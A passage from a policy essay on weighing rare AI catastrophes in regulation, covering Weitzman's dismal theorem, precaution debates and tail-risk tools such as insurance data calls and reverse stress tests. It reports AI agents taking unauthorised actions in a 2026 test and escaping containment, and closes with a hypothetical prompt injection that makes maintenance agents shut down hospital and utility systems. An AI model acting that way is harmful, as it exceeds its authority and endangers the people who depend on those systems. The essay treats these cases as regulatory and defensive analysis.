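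A ranking of precautions can be more reliable than the damage estimates behind it. Jackson and colleagues note that two models might give very different estimates of the yearly damage from AI but still show the same one of three precautions preventing the most. This is especially likely when the precautions all address the same danger. If one halves the chance of an attack and another cuts it by a tenth, the first prevents five times as much damage, whatever the original chance was. Comparing precautions against different dangers is harder. If a government is choosing between vaccines and stronger electricity grids, an error in the probability of a pandemic will distort the comparison.

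Ranges and rankings are little help to a regulator who has to enforce a numerical limit. If the law prohibited any model with more than a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, an estimate of between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 would not settle whether the model was legal. Aviation regulators can use such a limit because manufacturers have failure rates for most of the components in the calculation.

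The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which weighs benefits against expected harm, has the same problem, though less obviously. The model in the earlier example brought benefits of $20 billion a year and could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. If the yearly probability of that catastrophe is somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the expected loss is between $1 billion and $100 billion a year, so the model could pass or fail. Unless regulators specify which end of the range to use, the developer will have the same reason to report the lower one as the German banks had to report low chances of default.

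## Should rules give rare catastrophes more weight than routine harms?

People who agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe can still disagree about how much a government should spend to prevent it. Omitting a catastrophe from a rule is a mistake only if it deserved attention. Under the parity benchmark, a catastrophe deserves as much attention as routine harms with the same expected loss. Some economists and lawyers think it deserves more, while critics think speculative disasters already get too much.

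People also disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI leads to an outcome such as human extinction at 5%. Anyone who accepts a figure like that does not need to give the catastrophe extra weight, because equal weight would already make it a top priority.

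### When a large loss counts for more

Economists usually assume that a dollar matters more to people who have fewer of them. One common formula sets welfare at −1/C, where C is consumption as a share of today's level. A loss that leaves people with C then reduces their welfare by

1/C − 1 = (1 − C)/C

The top of the fraction is the share they lose. Dividing it by C gives large losses extra weight, so a 50% loss is multiplied by 2, a 90% loss by 10 and a 99% loss by 100.

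This formula gives hazard B almost no extra weight. Its trillion-dollar loss is roughly 1% of a year's world output, so its weight would be about 1.01 if everyone shared the loss equally. The weight would be higher if the loss fell on one region, and the formula doesn't count deaths. But for purely economic losses, extra weight matters mainly when a catastrophe would destroy a large part of what a society has.

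### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the expected loss from rare catastrophes may have no upper limit, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

One argument for giving rare catastrophes more weight starts from uncertainty about how widely losses vary. If losses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a loss above 6 is about one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the standard deviation is really 3, that chance rises to about 1 in 4,400. Almost all of the risk then comes from the possibility that the analyst has underestimated the standard deviation.

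Weitzman considered an analyst who has to estimate the spread of possible losses from past observations. The resulting distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme losses falls only slowly as they get larger. More data thins the tail, but no finite amount makes it as thin as a normal distribution's.

The expected loss depends on how fast the probability falls compared with how fast the harm grows. Under the welfare formula above, each further tenfold drop in consumption makes the welfare loss about ten times larger. If each such drop were half as likely as the one before, it would add five times as much to the expected loss, and the total would grow without limit. In Weitzman's model, the probabilities eventually fall even more slowly than that.

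Weitzman did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on prevention. People die if their consumption falls too far, so he set a floor under it, which depends on how much society values its own survival. Studies suggest that people value their own lives at very roughly 100 times their yearly consumption, and he presumed that the figure for civilisation was much higher. Let q be the probability of the catastrophe and V the value of survival, as a multiple of consumption. With the same welfare formula, the share of consumption worth giving up to eliminate the risk is

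qV / (1 + qV)

Weitzman's example uses a probability of 0.5% and a V of 1,000, which gives 5/6, or about 83%. The table shows how much the result varies with both numbers.

| Probability of catastrophe | V = 100 | V = 1,000 | V = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Nobody knows the right value of V, and Weitzman admitted that this makes cost-benefit analysis of such catastrophes very fragile. He still objected to the usual response of treating small and imprecise probabilities as zero. Analysts who leave out the tail should have to explain why it does not matter.

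Weitzman's list of other possible catastrophes included "runaway computer systems", but in 2009 he thought climate change was more worrying than any of them. He compared catastrophes by how well existing knowledge limits estimates of the danger. Astronomers know a good deal about the danger from asteroids because they can track orbits and count past impacts. Nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI, so by this test Weitzman's argument now seems to apply to it too.

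### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who developed one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that fat tails are not enough to produce an unlimited expected loss. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, worked out a simpler version of the theorem. Let α measure how strongly people dislike risk, and let k measure how quickly the probability of a deeper fall in consumption declines. A low k means a fat tail. The value of extra consumption is then unlimited only if

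α ≥ k + 1

Weitzman considered 2 a plausible value for α. To estimate k, Nordhaus used data on ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of at least about 15%, k was about 4.2, so α would have to be at least 5.2. For falls of more than 70%, k was about 2.4, and α would still have to be at least 3.4.

This is good evidence about national disasters but weaker evidence about global ones. When one country collapsed, others could still trade with it, send aid and take in refugees. The record also cannot include a disaster that ended civilisation, because nobody would have been left to record it.

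Nordhaus also objected to treating total ruin as infinitely bad. If deflecting a killer asteroid cost $10 trillion, a society that considered ruin infinitely bad would pay even if the probability of impact were 1 in 10^20. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive. A finite V removes this problem, as the bottom row of the table shows, so the two economists disagree less on this point than it first appears.

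The reply's most useful point for regulation is that Weitzman's theorem does not model policies. If nothing could deflect the largest asteroids, the danger from them should not affect what a government does. Likewise, however bad an AI catastrophe would be, regulators should credit a rule only with the part of the risk it would remove.

Nordhaus suggested a way to test whether rare extreme events matter to a decision. Suppose a city plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years and therefore bans building within 100 metres of a fault. It can repeat the analysis for the worst earthquake in 1,000 years and then in 10,000. If the distance barely changes, the city can safely stop there, but if it keeps growing, the decision depends on extreme events. Nordhaus had found no convincing case of this but wanted economists to keep looking, and mentioned "robotic enslavement" as one possibility.

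### Sunstein's narrower precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is best known in this debate as a critic of precaution. The strong form of the precautionary principle requires governments to regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to cause significant harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) called the strong form "literally paralyzing" because it forbids both regulating and doing nothing, since each carries risks.

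Sunstein (2006) nevertheless made an exception for catastrophes, arguing in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that governments should guard against the worst case if a catastrophe is possible. He gave three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, politicians delay because the costs come immediately and the benefits much later, and in some cases nobody knows the probabilities. The first two reasons support correcting neglect, so they justify giving catastrophes only the same weight as routine harms with the same expected loss. Only the third could justify giving them more.

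In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) recommended paying to keep the option of preventing irreversible harms later. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model for anyone to download, and waiting a year would cost $1 billion in lost benefits. If there is a 1-in-200 chance that a year of testing would reveal a danger that would otherwise cause $1 trillion of harm, waiting has an expected benefit of $5 billion. The argument is weaker for a model that the developer runs on its own servers, because the developer can withdraw it.

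The philosopher Huw Price would give catastrophes extra weight by changing the burden of proof. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that people who dismiss a possible AI catastrophe should have to show that it is extremely unlikely. Emergency departments treat chest pain in a similar way, investigating many cases that turn out to be harmless, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. It also matters who estimates the risk. NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for the Space Shuttle, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked after the 1986 *Challenger* disaster put it at about 1 in 100.

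### Disasters that anyone could invent

Giving catastrophes extra weight could let small, invented probabilities justify almost any cost. Suppose a campaigner tells a regulator that a translation app might set off a chain of events that ends civilisation. If the regulator values civilisation at $100,000 trillion and puts the chance at one in a billion, the expected loss is $100 million, enough to justify banning most apps. The regulator cannot disprove the claim, and a court could not sensibly review the decision. The developer could equally claim that banning the app might end civilisation.

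Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". Price thinks the worry is reasonable but doesn't apply to AI, because people in the field estimate probabilities of disaster that are far from tiny. Critics who think those estimates are invented too will not be satisfied. A regulator could instead ask for a plausible mechanism and evidence for at least some of its steps. A model that can guide novices through dangerous laboratory work would meet that standard, unlike the translation app.

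### Do disaster warnings distract from present harms?

Other critics object that concern about catastrophe diverts attention from existing harms. AI systems already discriminate against job applicants, spread false information and help people make sexual images of others without their consent. These harms have identifiable victims, and regulators know how to investigate many of them. A regulator with 50 staff that assigns 20 to hypothetical pandemics has 20 fewer to help those victims. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which Price criticises, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It added that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies attract investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

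Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential threats from AI distract the public. In 2024, they ran three experiments with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential threats, while others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. All participants then rated different kinds of risk.

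The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. The main contrary result came from the second experiment, where they lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment, where every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

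This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people care less about discrimination. We can infer little from it about the effects of years of such coverage, or about how legislators and regulators divide their time and money. In 2026 the EU began enforcing its duties on systemic risk while postponing its rules for high-risk uses such as CV-sorting software. Missing technical standards and pressure to reduce burdens on business explain the delay at least as well as the trade-off the critics fear does.

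Events in 2026 have made parts of the disaster scenario harder to dismiss. Butterick (2026), a lawyer for people suing AI companies, accepts in the September post *Big AI to humanity* that AI systems could break out of the environments meant to contain them, and notes that this is already happening. Butterick still thinks stories about AI-designed superviruses mainly express fear and do not help anyone find realistic policies.

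### What precaution costs

Kapoor and Narayanan of AI Snake Oil argue against drastic precautions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They consider a restriction more "extraordinary" if it rests on anticipated harm, burdens people who would not cause that harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process. A ban on releasing certain models could do all three, and would also withhold the models from the many people who would use them well.

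Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations rolled back the limits, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. They also worry that emergency powers will spread, and cite the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as a sign that this has begun. Restricting the leading models might gain little time, because the best freely downloadable ones are only months behind. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it.

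In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Martin Ebers objects to the EU's AI Act on different grounds. Ebers supports matching rules to risks but argues that important parts of the Act fail to do so. One is the category of general-purpose models. Risk normally depends on how a system is used, and these models have no single use. Ebers thinks the threshold for computing power does not solve this, because a smaller model can be just as dangerous. Ebers also thinks lawmakers chose the high-risk uses through political bargaining, with little evidence, and failed to weigh benefits against risks. For example, an opaque medical system might diagnose patients more accurately than one that doctors can fully understand.

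CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported Ebers's research, but that does not refute it. The point about benefits is sound, because parity requires a regulator to count the benefits a rule would prevent. The demand for evidence is harder to apply to catastrophes. A regulator who acted only on well-documented harms would ignore any harm that had not happened yet, which is the neglect critics such as Kolt complain about. Ebers accepts that risk-based regulation struggles with unknown risks and usually needs other rules alongside it.

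### Ordinary harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a critic of the EU's definition of systemic risk, rejects the choice between present harms and catastrophes. She argues that an AI catastrophe could result from an accumulation of smaller harms, as well as from the single decisive event many people imagine, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Manipulation, insecure software and concentrated economic power could each weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived causes irreversible collapse.

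Suppose a country can cope with any shock costing up to $1 trillion, the chance of a larger one is 1 in 1,000 each year, and shocks twice as large are half as likely. If years of fraud and disinformation halve the country's ability to cope, any shock above $500 billion would overwhelm it, and the yearly chance of collapse would double to 1 in 500. Preventing the fraud would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, but an assessor who lists each harm separately would miss this benefit.

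It is hard to tell which harms accumulate. Some make a society stronger, as when a cyberattack leads companies to fix their software. Almost any harm could somehow contribute to a collapse, so a regulator who adopted this view without asking for a specific mechanism would again be relying on invented disasters. Still, the argument gives campaigners against present harms and people worried about extinction a reason to support some of the same rules.

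### Resilience

Another way to avoid the choice is to make society better at withstanding harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience "the most neglected component" of defences against AI risks. In November they announced a research organisation to work on it and related problems. In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan described AI as a "normal technology" that would spread slowly. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change, but they now call AI transformative and treat the automation of AI research as a serious possibility.

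In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan propose that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their orders better and that governments track dangerous biological materials. They also propose helping hospitals, schools and power grids use AI to find weaknesses in their systems. In 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations a powerful hacking model so that they could secure their software. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the project important but think it reaches too few of the institutions at risk.

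The value of resilience measures, such as vaccines and early warning systems, depends less on disputed probabilities than the value of restricting AI models does. Suppose natural pandemics cause an expected loss of $100 billion a year, and AI adds between nothing and another $100 billion. Resilience measures that halved the damage from any pandemic would save between $50 billion and $100 billion a year. A restriction on AI models that halved only the risk added by AI would save between nothing and $50 billion.

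Kapoor and Narayanan blame the neglect of resilience on politics. Resilience requires money from Congress, cooperation between agencies and action by thousands of institutions, whereas a single order can restrict a few AI companies. But resilience is weakest against the catastrophes that deserve the most extra weight, such as extinction, which would leave nobody to recover. It can therefore replace restrictions on AI developers only for harms that leave enough of society standing to repair the damage, such as a cyberattack on a hospital with good backups.

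## What would tail-risk analysis built into AI rules look like?

Where resilience is not enough, rules for developers must address the worst cases. The record of bank regulation suggests checking five things in any proposal: whether someone other than the firm chooses the scenarios, whether those scenarios change as the risks change, whether they are severe, whether every large firm faces the same ones, and whether a bad result has consequences for the firm.

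### Kolt's five principles

Kolt followed the criticism of the EU drafts with five principles for regulators: anticipation, diversification, scalability, experimentation and more weight for worst cases.

Anticipation means looking for large-scale harms before they happen. Regulators face the Collingridge dilemma: while a technology is new, its effects are difficult to predict, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to change. Kolt wants governments to get information earlier by testing the leading models, making developers report on their own audits, and protecting and paying employees who disclose dangers.

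Diversification means using several safeguards that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Cloud companies could vet their customers, developers could limit access to their most capable models, and private auditors could compete to check them. Kolt also wants more than one regulator and quotes Jón Daníelsson, the early critic of Value-at-Risk (VaR), who thinks a single "super regulator" tends to prefer uniformity.

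Whether oversight can scale depends mostly on cost. If a system makes 10 million decisions a day and a person can review 500, reviewing every decision would take 20,000 people. Kolt would rather pay for software that audits other software, and accepts that some of it will fail.

To illustrate experimentation, Kolt imagines a regulator that pays people to find flaws in high-risk AI systems. It randomly assigns them different rewards to see which works best, then secretly plants flaws to see whether anyone finds them. Planting flaws is especially useful for rare dangers because the regulator doesn't have to wait for real failures to have some to count. If people find 15 of 20 planted flaws, they are probably missing about a quarter of the real ones, provided the real ones are no harder to find.

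Kolt's last principle is that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should give more weight to worst-case outcomes. Suppose a regulator has three options for a new model that may turn out to be safe or dangerous.

| Option | If the model is safe | If the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | Gain of $100 billion | Loss of $1 trillion |
| Release after testing | Gain of $80 billion | Loss of $200 billion |
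| Ban | No gain | Loss of $50 billion |

The ban has a cost because defenders would lack this model while attackers would still have others. If there is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours immediate release, which has an expected gain of $89 billion, compared with $77 billion for release after testing. Multiplying the losses by any number between about 2.5 and 53 makes release after testing the best option, and a larger number makes the ban best.

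Kolt doesn't give a number. When nobody can assign probabilities, Kolt points to Sunstein's discussion of maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. In the example, maximin would select the ban even if the chance of danger were one in a billion. Sunstein considers maximin a poor general guide to policy, and Kolt accepts that regulation can backfire, for example by slowing research that would make AI safer.

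Without a fixed weight, an agency could make whatever decision it liked and add a paragraph about worst cases afterwards. A legislature could make this harder by requiring the agency to publish the weight at which its decision would change, 2.5 in this case, and to justify using a weight above or below it.

### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose that the US government write AI disaster scenarios and make insurers estimate the cost. The proposal follows the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which dates from 2002 and requires insurers to offer businesses cover against terrorism. The government pays most of the losses above a certain level. Since 2017 insurers have also had to answer a yearly data call, which includes a new hypothetical attack each time.

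The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), the form for large insurers, describes a hypothetical attack on Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Terrorists seize a cargo jet and blow it up 70 metres above the ground with the force of 10 tons of TNT. The insurer must assume total destruction of property within 100 metres, 50% damage out to 300 metres and 25% out to 500. At the same moment, malware helps to shut down a large cloud provider across the United States, and service returns in four steps over a week. All insurers work from the same scenario, but each must choose the provider whose failure would cost it the most, which makes it look for its own weak point.

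The insurer finds the buildings, workers and cloud customers it covers, adds up the claims and works out who would pay them. Suppose it earned $1 billion in the relevant premiums the year before and faces $500 million in claims. Its deductible is 20% of those premiums, or $200 million. Of the remaining $300 million, the government pays 80%, or $240 million, and the insurer pays $60 million. The Treasury estimates that the whole form takes about 90 hours to complete.

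The notice of the U.S. Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026) set a deadline of 15 May for insurers to respond. Small insurers do not have to answer the questions about the attack, and the smallest are exempt from the data call.

The U.S. Treasury published the results in June in its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Insured losses came to about $14.6 billion, nearly ten times the figure for the previous year's scenario, an attack on Newark, New Jersey. Cyber policies accounted for about $12.9 billion, and damage to buildings and harm to workers for $1.6 billion. The government would pay about $4.8 billion and recover more than that through surcharges on commercial policyholders. No terrorist has attacked the area, known as Data Center Alley, but the government now has an estimate of how much more the loss of cloud services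 would cost insurers than the explosion.

For AI, the government would write a disaster scenario and insurers would estimate what it would cost them under their existing policies. Carpenter and his co-authors expect critics to object that AI disasters are too unpredictable. They reply that the consequences, such as a pandemic or a massive cyberattack, would often resemble events insurers already study, and that few people thought terrorism was insurable in autumn 2001. The terrorism programme costs the government only $4–7 million a year to run.

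The argument that underwriters would keep wild scenarios in check is less convincing, because the data call, unlike the process in *Dark Speculation*, requests only cost information. To calm anyone's fears, a data call for AI would need a separate question about likelihood.

Insured losses can also be a poor measure of harm. If insurers excluded AI-related losses from all their policies, the estimated insured losses from an AI disaster would fall to zero, but the harm would be the same. The Ashburn scenario was also fairly mild. Its losses were far below the programme's $100 billion cap, whereas one risk-modelling firm's estimates for nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attacks reach $625 billion.

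A bad result leads to a report to Congress but does not oblige an insurer to hold more capital or drop a customer, so insurers have little reason either to cheat or to try hard. Moody's is developing a tool that would sort the losses into the required categories. If most insurers bought the same tool for the underlying estimates, one firm's mistakes could appear in hundreds of answers. Carpenter and colleagues emphasise that insurers and officials improve with practice, and note that the Treasury checks its figures against the states'.

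An AI version of the terrorism insurance programme would probably need its own law. The think tank FDD (2026) told the Treasury that the programme was not designed for cyber risk and that terrorism is probably only a fraction of the cyber risk companies want to insure. The same is true of AI, where an accident might not involve a terrorist. Snape reports in *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop* that the programme expires at the end of 2027, but that the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 in June to extend it through 2034.

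### Compute, autonomy and reach

Mehta would attach consequences directly to a measurement, as Basel III, the main package of bank rules after the crisis, attaches capital requirements to risk-weighted assets. The scheme covers AI that developers use internally, often before anyone outside has access to it. Its main measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk, is the product of three numbers:

ECAR = C × A × R

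C is the computing power used in training. A is the model's autonomy, from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, also from 0 to 1, relative to the most widely deployed model.

Mehta works through an invented Model X, a research assistant that about 400 employees use. It took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. It has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot release code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Its reach is only 0.15, although other systems use code that it writes. The product is

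3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

The lab has disclosed too little for the regulator to be sure of this figure, so the regulator instead uses the highest values that autonomy and reach could have. These are 0.85 and 0.25, which give 6.4 × 10^25. That puts Model X in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25. The scoring is meant to penalise secrecy by giving the lab a higher score the less it reveals.

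Two other measures matter. The first is the hours people have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access to the model. The lab's own team spent 1,200 hours, which count as 360, and outside testers add 228 weighted hours. The second is a score for how reliably the model behaves under pressure.

| Measure | Model X | Requirement in the strictest tier |
|---|---|---|
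| Weighted hours of testing | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Robustness score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

Model X fails both. The lab would have to restrict its network access, stop it from writing code for other systems until an independent audit is done, and freeze the number of users and tools. An independent team would test it before anyone relaxed the limits.

The arithmetic does not quite support Mehta's claim that the result came from the lab revealing too little about the model's tools. Even if the lab proved that autonomy was exactly 0.70, the upper estimate of reach would keep the score at 5.25 × 10^25, which is still in the strictest tier. The lab would have to disclose more about reach to leave that tier.

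Mehta thinks gaming is the most important way the scheme could fail. To limit it, assessors would have to use standard tables to score autonomy and reach, labs would publish the standard score beside their own, and outside auditors could penalise false reports. Basel's output floor, set at 72.5% of the standard figure, has a similar purpose. A lab might also split Model X into two assistants with half the reach each, so that both scored 3.2 × 10^25 and left the strictest tier. Mehta would counter this by basing the largest labs' requirements on their whole footprint as well as on each model.

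Some weaknesses come from the formula. A specialised biology model trained with 10^24 operations could score at most 10^24, a fiftieth of the strictest tier's threshold, however dangerous it was. Because autonomy is measured relative to the rest of the industry, scores would stay the same if all the labs' assistants became twice as autonomous. Mehta would track industry-wide progress with a separate index, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities, and tighten the requirements when the index rises quickly.

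Two agencies in the US Commerce Department would run the scheme. One would collect reports and the other would check them for patterns that no single lab could see, such as several labs crossing the same danger threshold at about the same time. Neither agency has the legal power to demand these reports, so Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot. Mehta also warns that a government could use the reports to spy on labs or coerce them, and suggests strict limits on their use and an expiry date after which the scheme would end unless legislators renewed it.

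### Starting from the failure

Mehta's formula shows how much damage a model might do but not how the damage would happen. A reverse stress test can help explain this because it starts from a failure and works backward to how it could happen. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) extends banks' model testing, including reverse stress tests, to AI agents, which take actions such as sending payments. Nagaraj and Lee work in the Federal Reserve System but wrote in a personal capacity.

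For example, a bank that uses 1,000 agents to pay its bills and move its money could start by assuming it has been unable to make payments for three days. Its staff would work back to possible causes, such as a faulty update to the model behind all the agents, or a fraudulent message that every agent obeyed. For each cause, they would ask what could have stopped it. They might decide to run some agents on another company's model, or to cap daily transfers at a level no agent can change.

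Sharing a model affects the agents' tail risk more than their number does. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, an average of about 19 of the 1,000 agents (1.9%) fail on the worst 1% of days. In a fleet of 100,000, the share falls to about 1.1%. But if a fault in the shared model makes all the agents fail together, the whole fleet fails on those days, whatever its size. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so a test of average reliability would not detect the difference.

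Nagaraj and Lee prove a stronger result about irreversible harm. In their model, monitoring cannot remove this risk, so the only remedies are to make the harmful action impossible or to reduce dependence on the shared model beforehand. The proof assumes that a reviewer cannot catch the action in time, which is reasonable for an instant transfer but not for one the bank holds for an hour. Their simulations also use illustrative numbers. Still, the result suggests that a bank's reverse stress test should usually lead to a change in the system, not just a promise to watch it more closely.

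A firm could make a reverse stress test easy by choosing a failure so unlikely that nobody would expect it to act, such as the collapse of every cloud provider at once. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the failure and leaving the firm to find the causes. But even an honest firm cannot see how many competitors rely on the same model, so Nagaraj and Lee want regulators to limit shared dependence across the industry.

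### Insurers instead of auditors

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have each large developer hire its own independent verifier. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that this creates a conflict of interest, because a verifier that is too strict may lose the customer. Weil would make developers buy liability insurance instead, so that the insurer assessing the risk has its own money at stake.

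Suppose the law requires $20 billion of cover, about the most that Trout thinks commercial insurers could offer one company. If an insurer puts the yearly chance of a claim for the full amount at 1 in 1,000, the expected payout is $20 million a year, and at 1 in 100 it is $200 million. A developer that could prove its model carried the lower risk would save about $180 million a year in premiums. Insurers could demand test results before setting a price, and could refuse any developer they considered too dangerous. If cover were a condition of release, a developer that every insurer refused could not release its model.

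A limit on insurance cover creates the same problem as VaR's cut-off. An insurer with a $20 billion limit loses the same amount in a $20 billion accident as in a $1 trillion catastrophe. A safeguard that reduced the catastrophe to the smaller accident would prevent $980 billion of harm but would not lower the developer's premium. Compulsory insurance therefore does not fully solve the judgment-proof problem.

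Developers could also shop for a careless insurer. An insurer that put the yearly chance of a claim at 1 in 10,000 when it was really 1 in 1,000 would undercut its rivals, and would still have a 99% chance of going ten years without one. AIG sold credit insurance too cheaply for years before 2008. Weil's argument that insurers have capital at stake therefore depends on insurance supervisors ensuring that insurers hold enough of it. Supervisors could check this by giving every insurer the same AI disaster to price, as in Carpenter's proposal.

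### Value-at-Risk for AI

The proposals so far try to measure or prevent losses that VaR would leave out. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) applies VaR itself to AI, to replace checklists and risk matrices with figures. In the main example, criminals try between one and ten times a year to tamper with a company's data so that its automated selection system favours men. A successful attempt costs the company $1,000–8,000 in lost work and often a further $4,000–14,000 in fines and legal judgments. Across 1,000 simulations, the average loss is $55,884 a year.

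Enríquez then discards the lowest and highest tenths of the results and takes the 95th percentile of the rest, which is $81,589. This figure is less cautious than "95th percentile" suggests, because the 95th percentile of the middle 80% is only the 86th percentile of all the results. In the simulation, the company would lose more than $81,589 in about one year in seven. Adding a 1-in-1,000 chance of a trillion-dollar loss would hardly change the figure.

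Enríquez also estimates harm to people's rights mainly from the fines authorities are likely to impose, on the grounds that the harm itself is hard to measure. This is practical for a privacy breach. But the EU AI Act caps fines, so under this method a catastrophe could cost a company little more in fines than a serious breach.

The method may help a company budget for frequent problems, as Enríquez intended. A regulator who used it for every AI risk would repeat the mistake of the 1996 bank rule, with a less cautious cut-off.

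The table compares the proposals on the five points from banking.

| Proposal | Who chooses the scenario | How it stays current | Severity | Same for all firms | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data call for AI disasters | The government | New scenario every year | Moderate so far | Yes | A report to Congress |
| Basel-style limits on models | Nobody; the regulator scores the model | At least yearly review | Depends on the tests | Same formula | Restrictions set in advance |
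| Reverse stress test | The firm, unless the regulator names the failure | Regular repeats | High, since the firm assumes failure | No | Depends on managers and supervisors |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | Renewal of the policy | Only up to the limit of cover | No | Higher premium or no cover |
| Value-at-Risk for AI | The firm | New data | Low | No | Depends on managers |

A regulator could combine the data call's common scenario with the consequences in Mehta's scheme, since each lacks what the other has.

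### Exercises in 2025 and 2026

Governments have begun to run parts of such a test. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents cybersecurity tasks in 122 test runs and recorded 19 unauthorised actions. The agents used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and some reached real systems outside the test, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The institute found no resulting harm, so these were near misses that injury records would leave out. Testing in Britain is still voluntary, although the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has not ruled out a law making it mandatory.

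After a parliamentary committee called for AI-specific stress tests, the Bank of England confirmed by April 2026 that it was developing simulations of the shared-model problem, in which AI agents all trade the same way, according to Aveni, a company that sells AI to financial firms. Carpenter and his co-authors report that RAND, a US research organisation, has run war games in which people lose control of an AI model, and that it concluded governments lacked a common framework for responding.

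These exercises covered individual models, markets and governments. None had several developers respond to the same disaster scenario so that a regulator could compare their answers.

### An illustration of a sector-wide test

The following test is hypothetical, and all its figures are invented. A regulator gives four developers, Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm, a scenario in which an attacker has hidden an instruction in the manual for a widely used program. AI agents that maintain computers for hospitals, banks and utilities read the manual, and some obey the instruction and shut down the systems they manage.

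Each developer has 60 days to submit four things:

- the share of 1,000 trial attacks in which its agent obeys such an instruction;
- the number of critical organisations that use the agent;
- the time it would need to stop the agent everywhere, which it must demonstrate in a drill;
- a list of the outside suppliers that its safeguards depend on.

An independent team repeats the trial attacks. The regulator assumes that each affected organisation loses $5 million an hour, and calculates

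loss = share of attacks that work × organisations × hours × $5 million

| Developer | Attacks that work, own test | Attacks that work, independent test | Critical organisations | Hours to stop the agent | Loss, using the independent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 2% | 2% | 400 | 6 | $0.24 billion |
| Birch | 1% | 6% | 300 | 4 | $0.36 billion |
| Cedar | 3% | 3% | 1,000 | 48 | $7.2 billion |
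| Elm | 4% | 5% | 100 | 168 | $4.2 billion |

Elm's customers download its model and run it themselves, so Elm cannot switch it off. The regulator assumes the customers would need a week to do so. The four losses add up to $12 billion.

The supplier lists show that Ash and Cedar use the same company's filter to catch hidden instructions. Neither knew the other used it. The regulator therefore runs a second version in which the attacker can get past the filter, and the independent team finds that 20% of attacks then work on both agents. Ash's loss rises to $2.4 billion and Cedar's to $48 billion, bringing the total to about $55 billion.

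Before the test, the regulator had announced that any developer with a loss above $10 billion in either version would have 90 days to reduce it or stop serving critical organisations. Cedar passes the first version but fails the second. If it learns to stop its agent in six hours instead of 48, its loss in the second version falls to $6 billion and the total to $13 billion.

The regulator can justify this change without knowing exactly how likely the attack is. The faster shutdown would prevent $42 billion of losses if the attack happened. If the yearly chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected saving is between $4.2 million and $420 million a year, so a shutdown system that costs $1 million a year is worth buying anywhere in that range.

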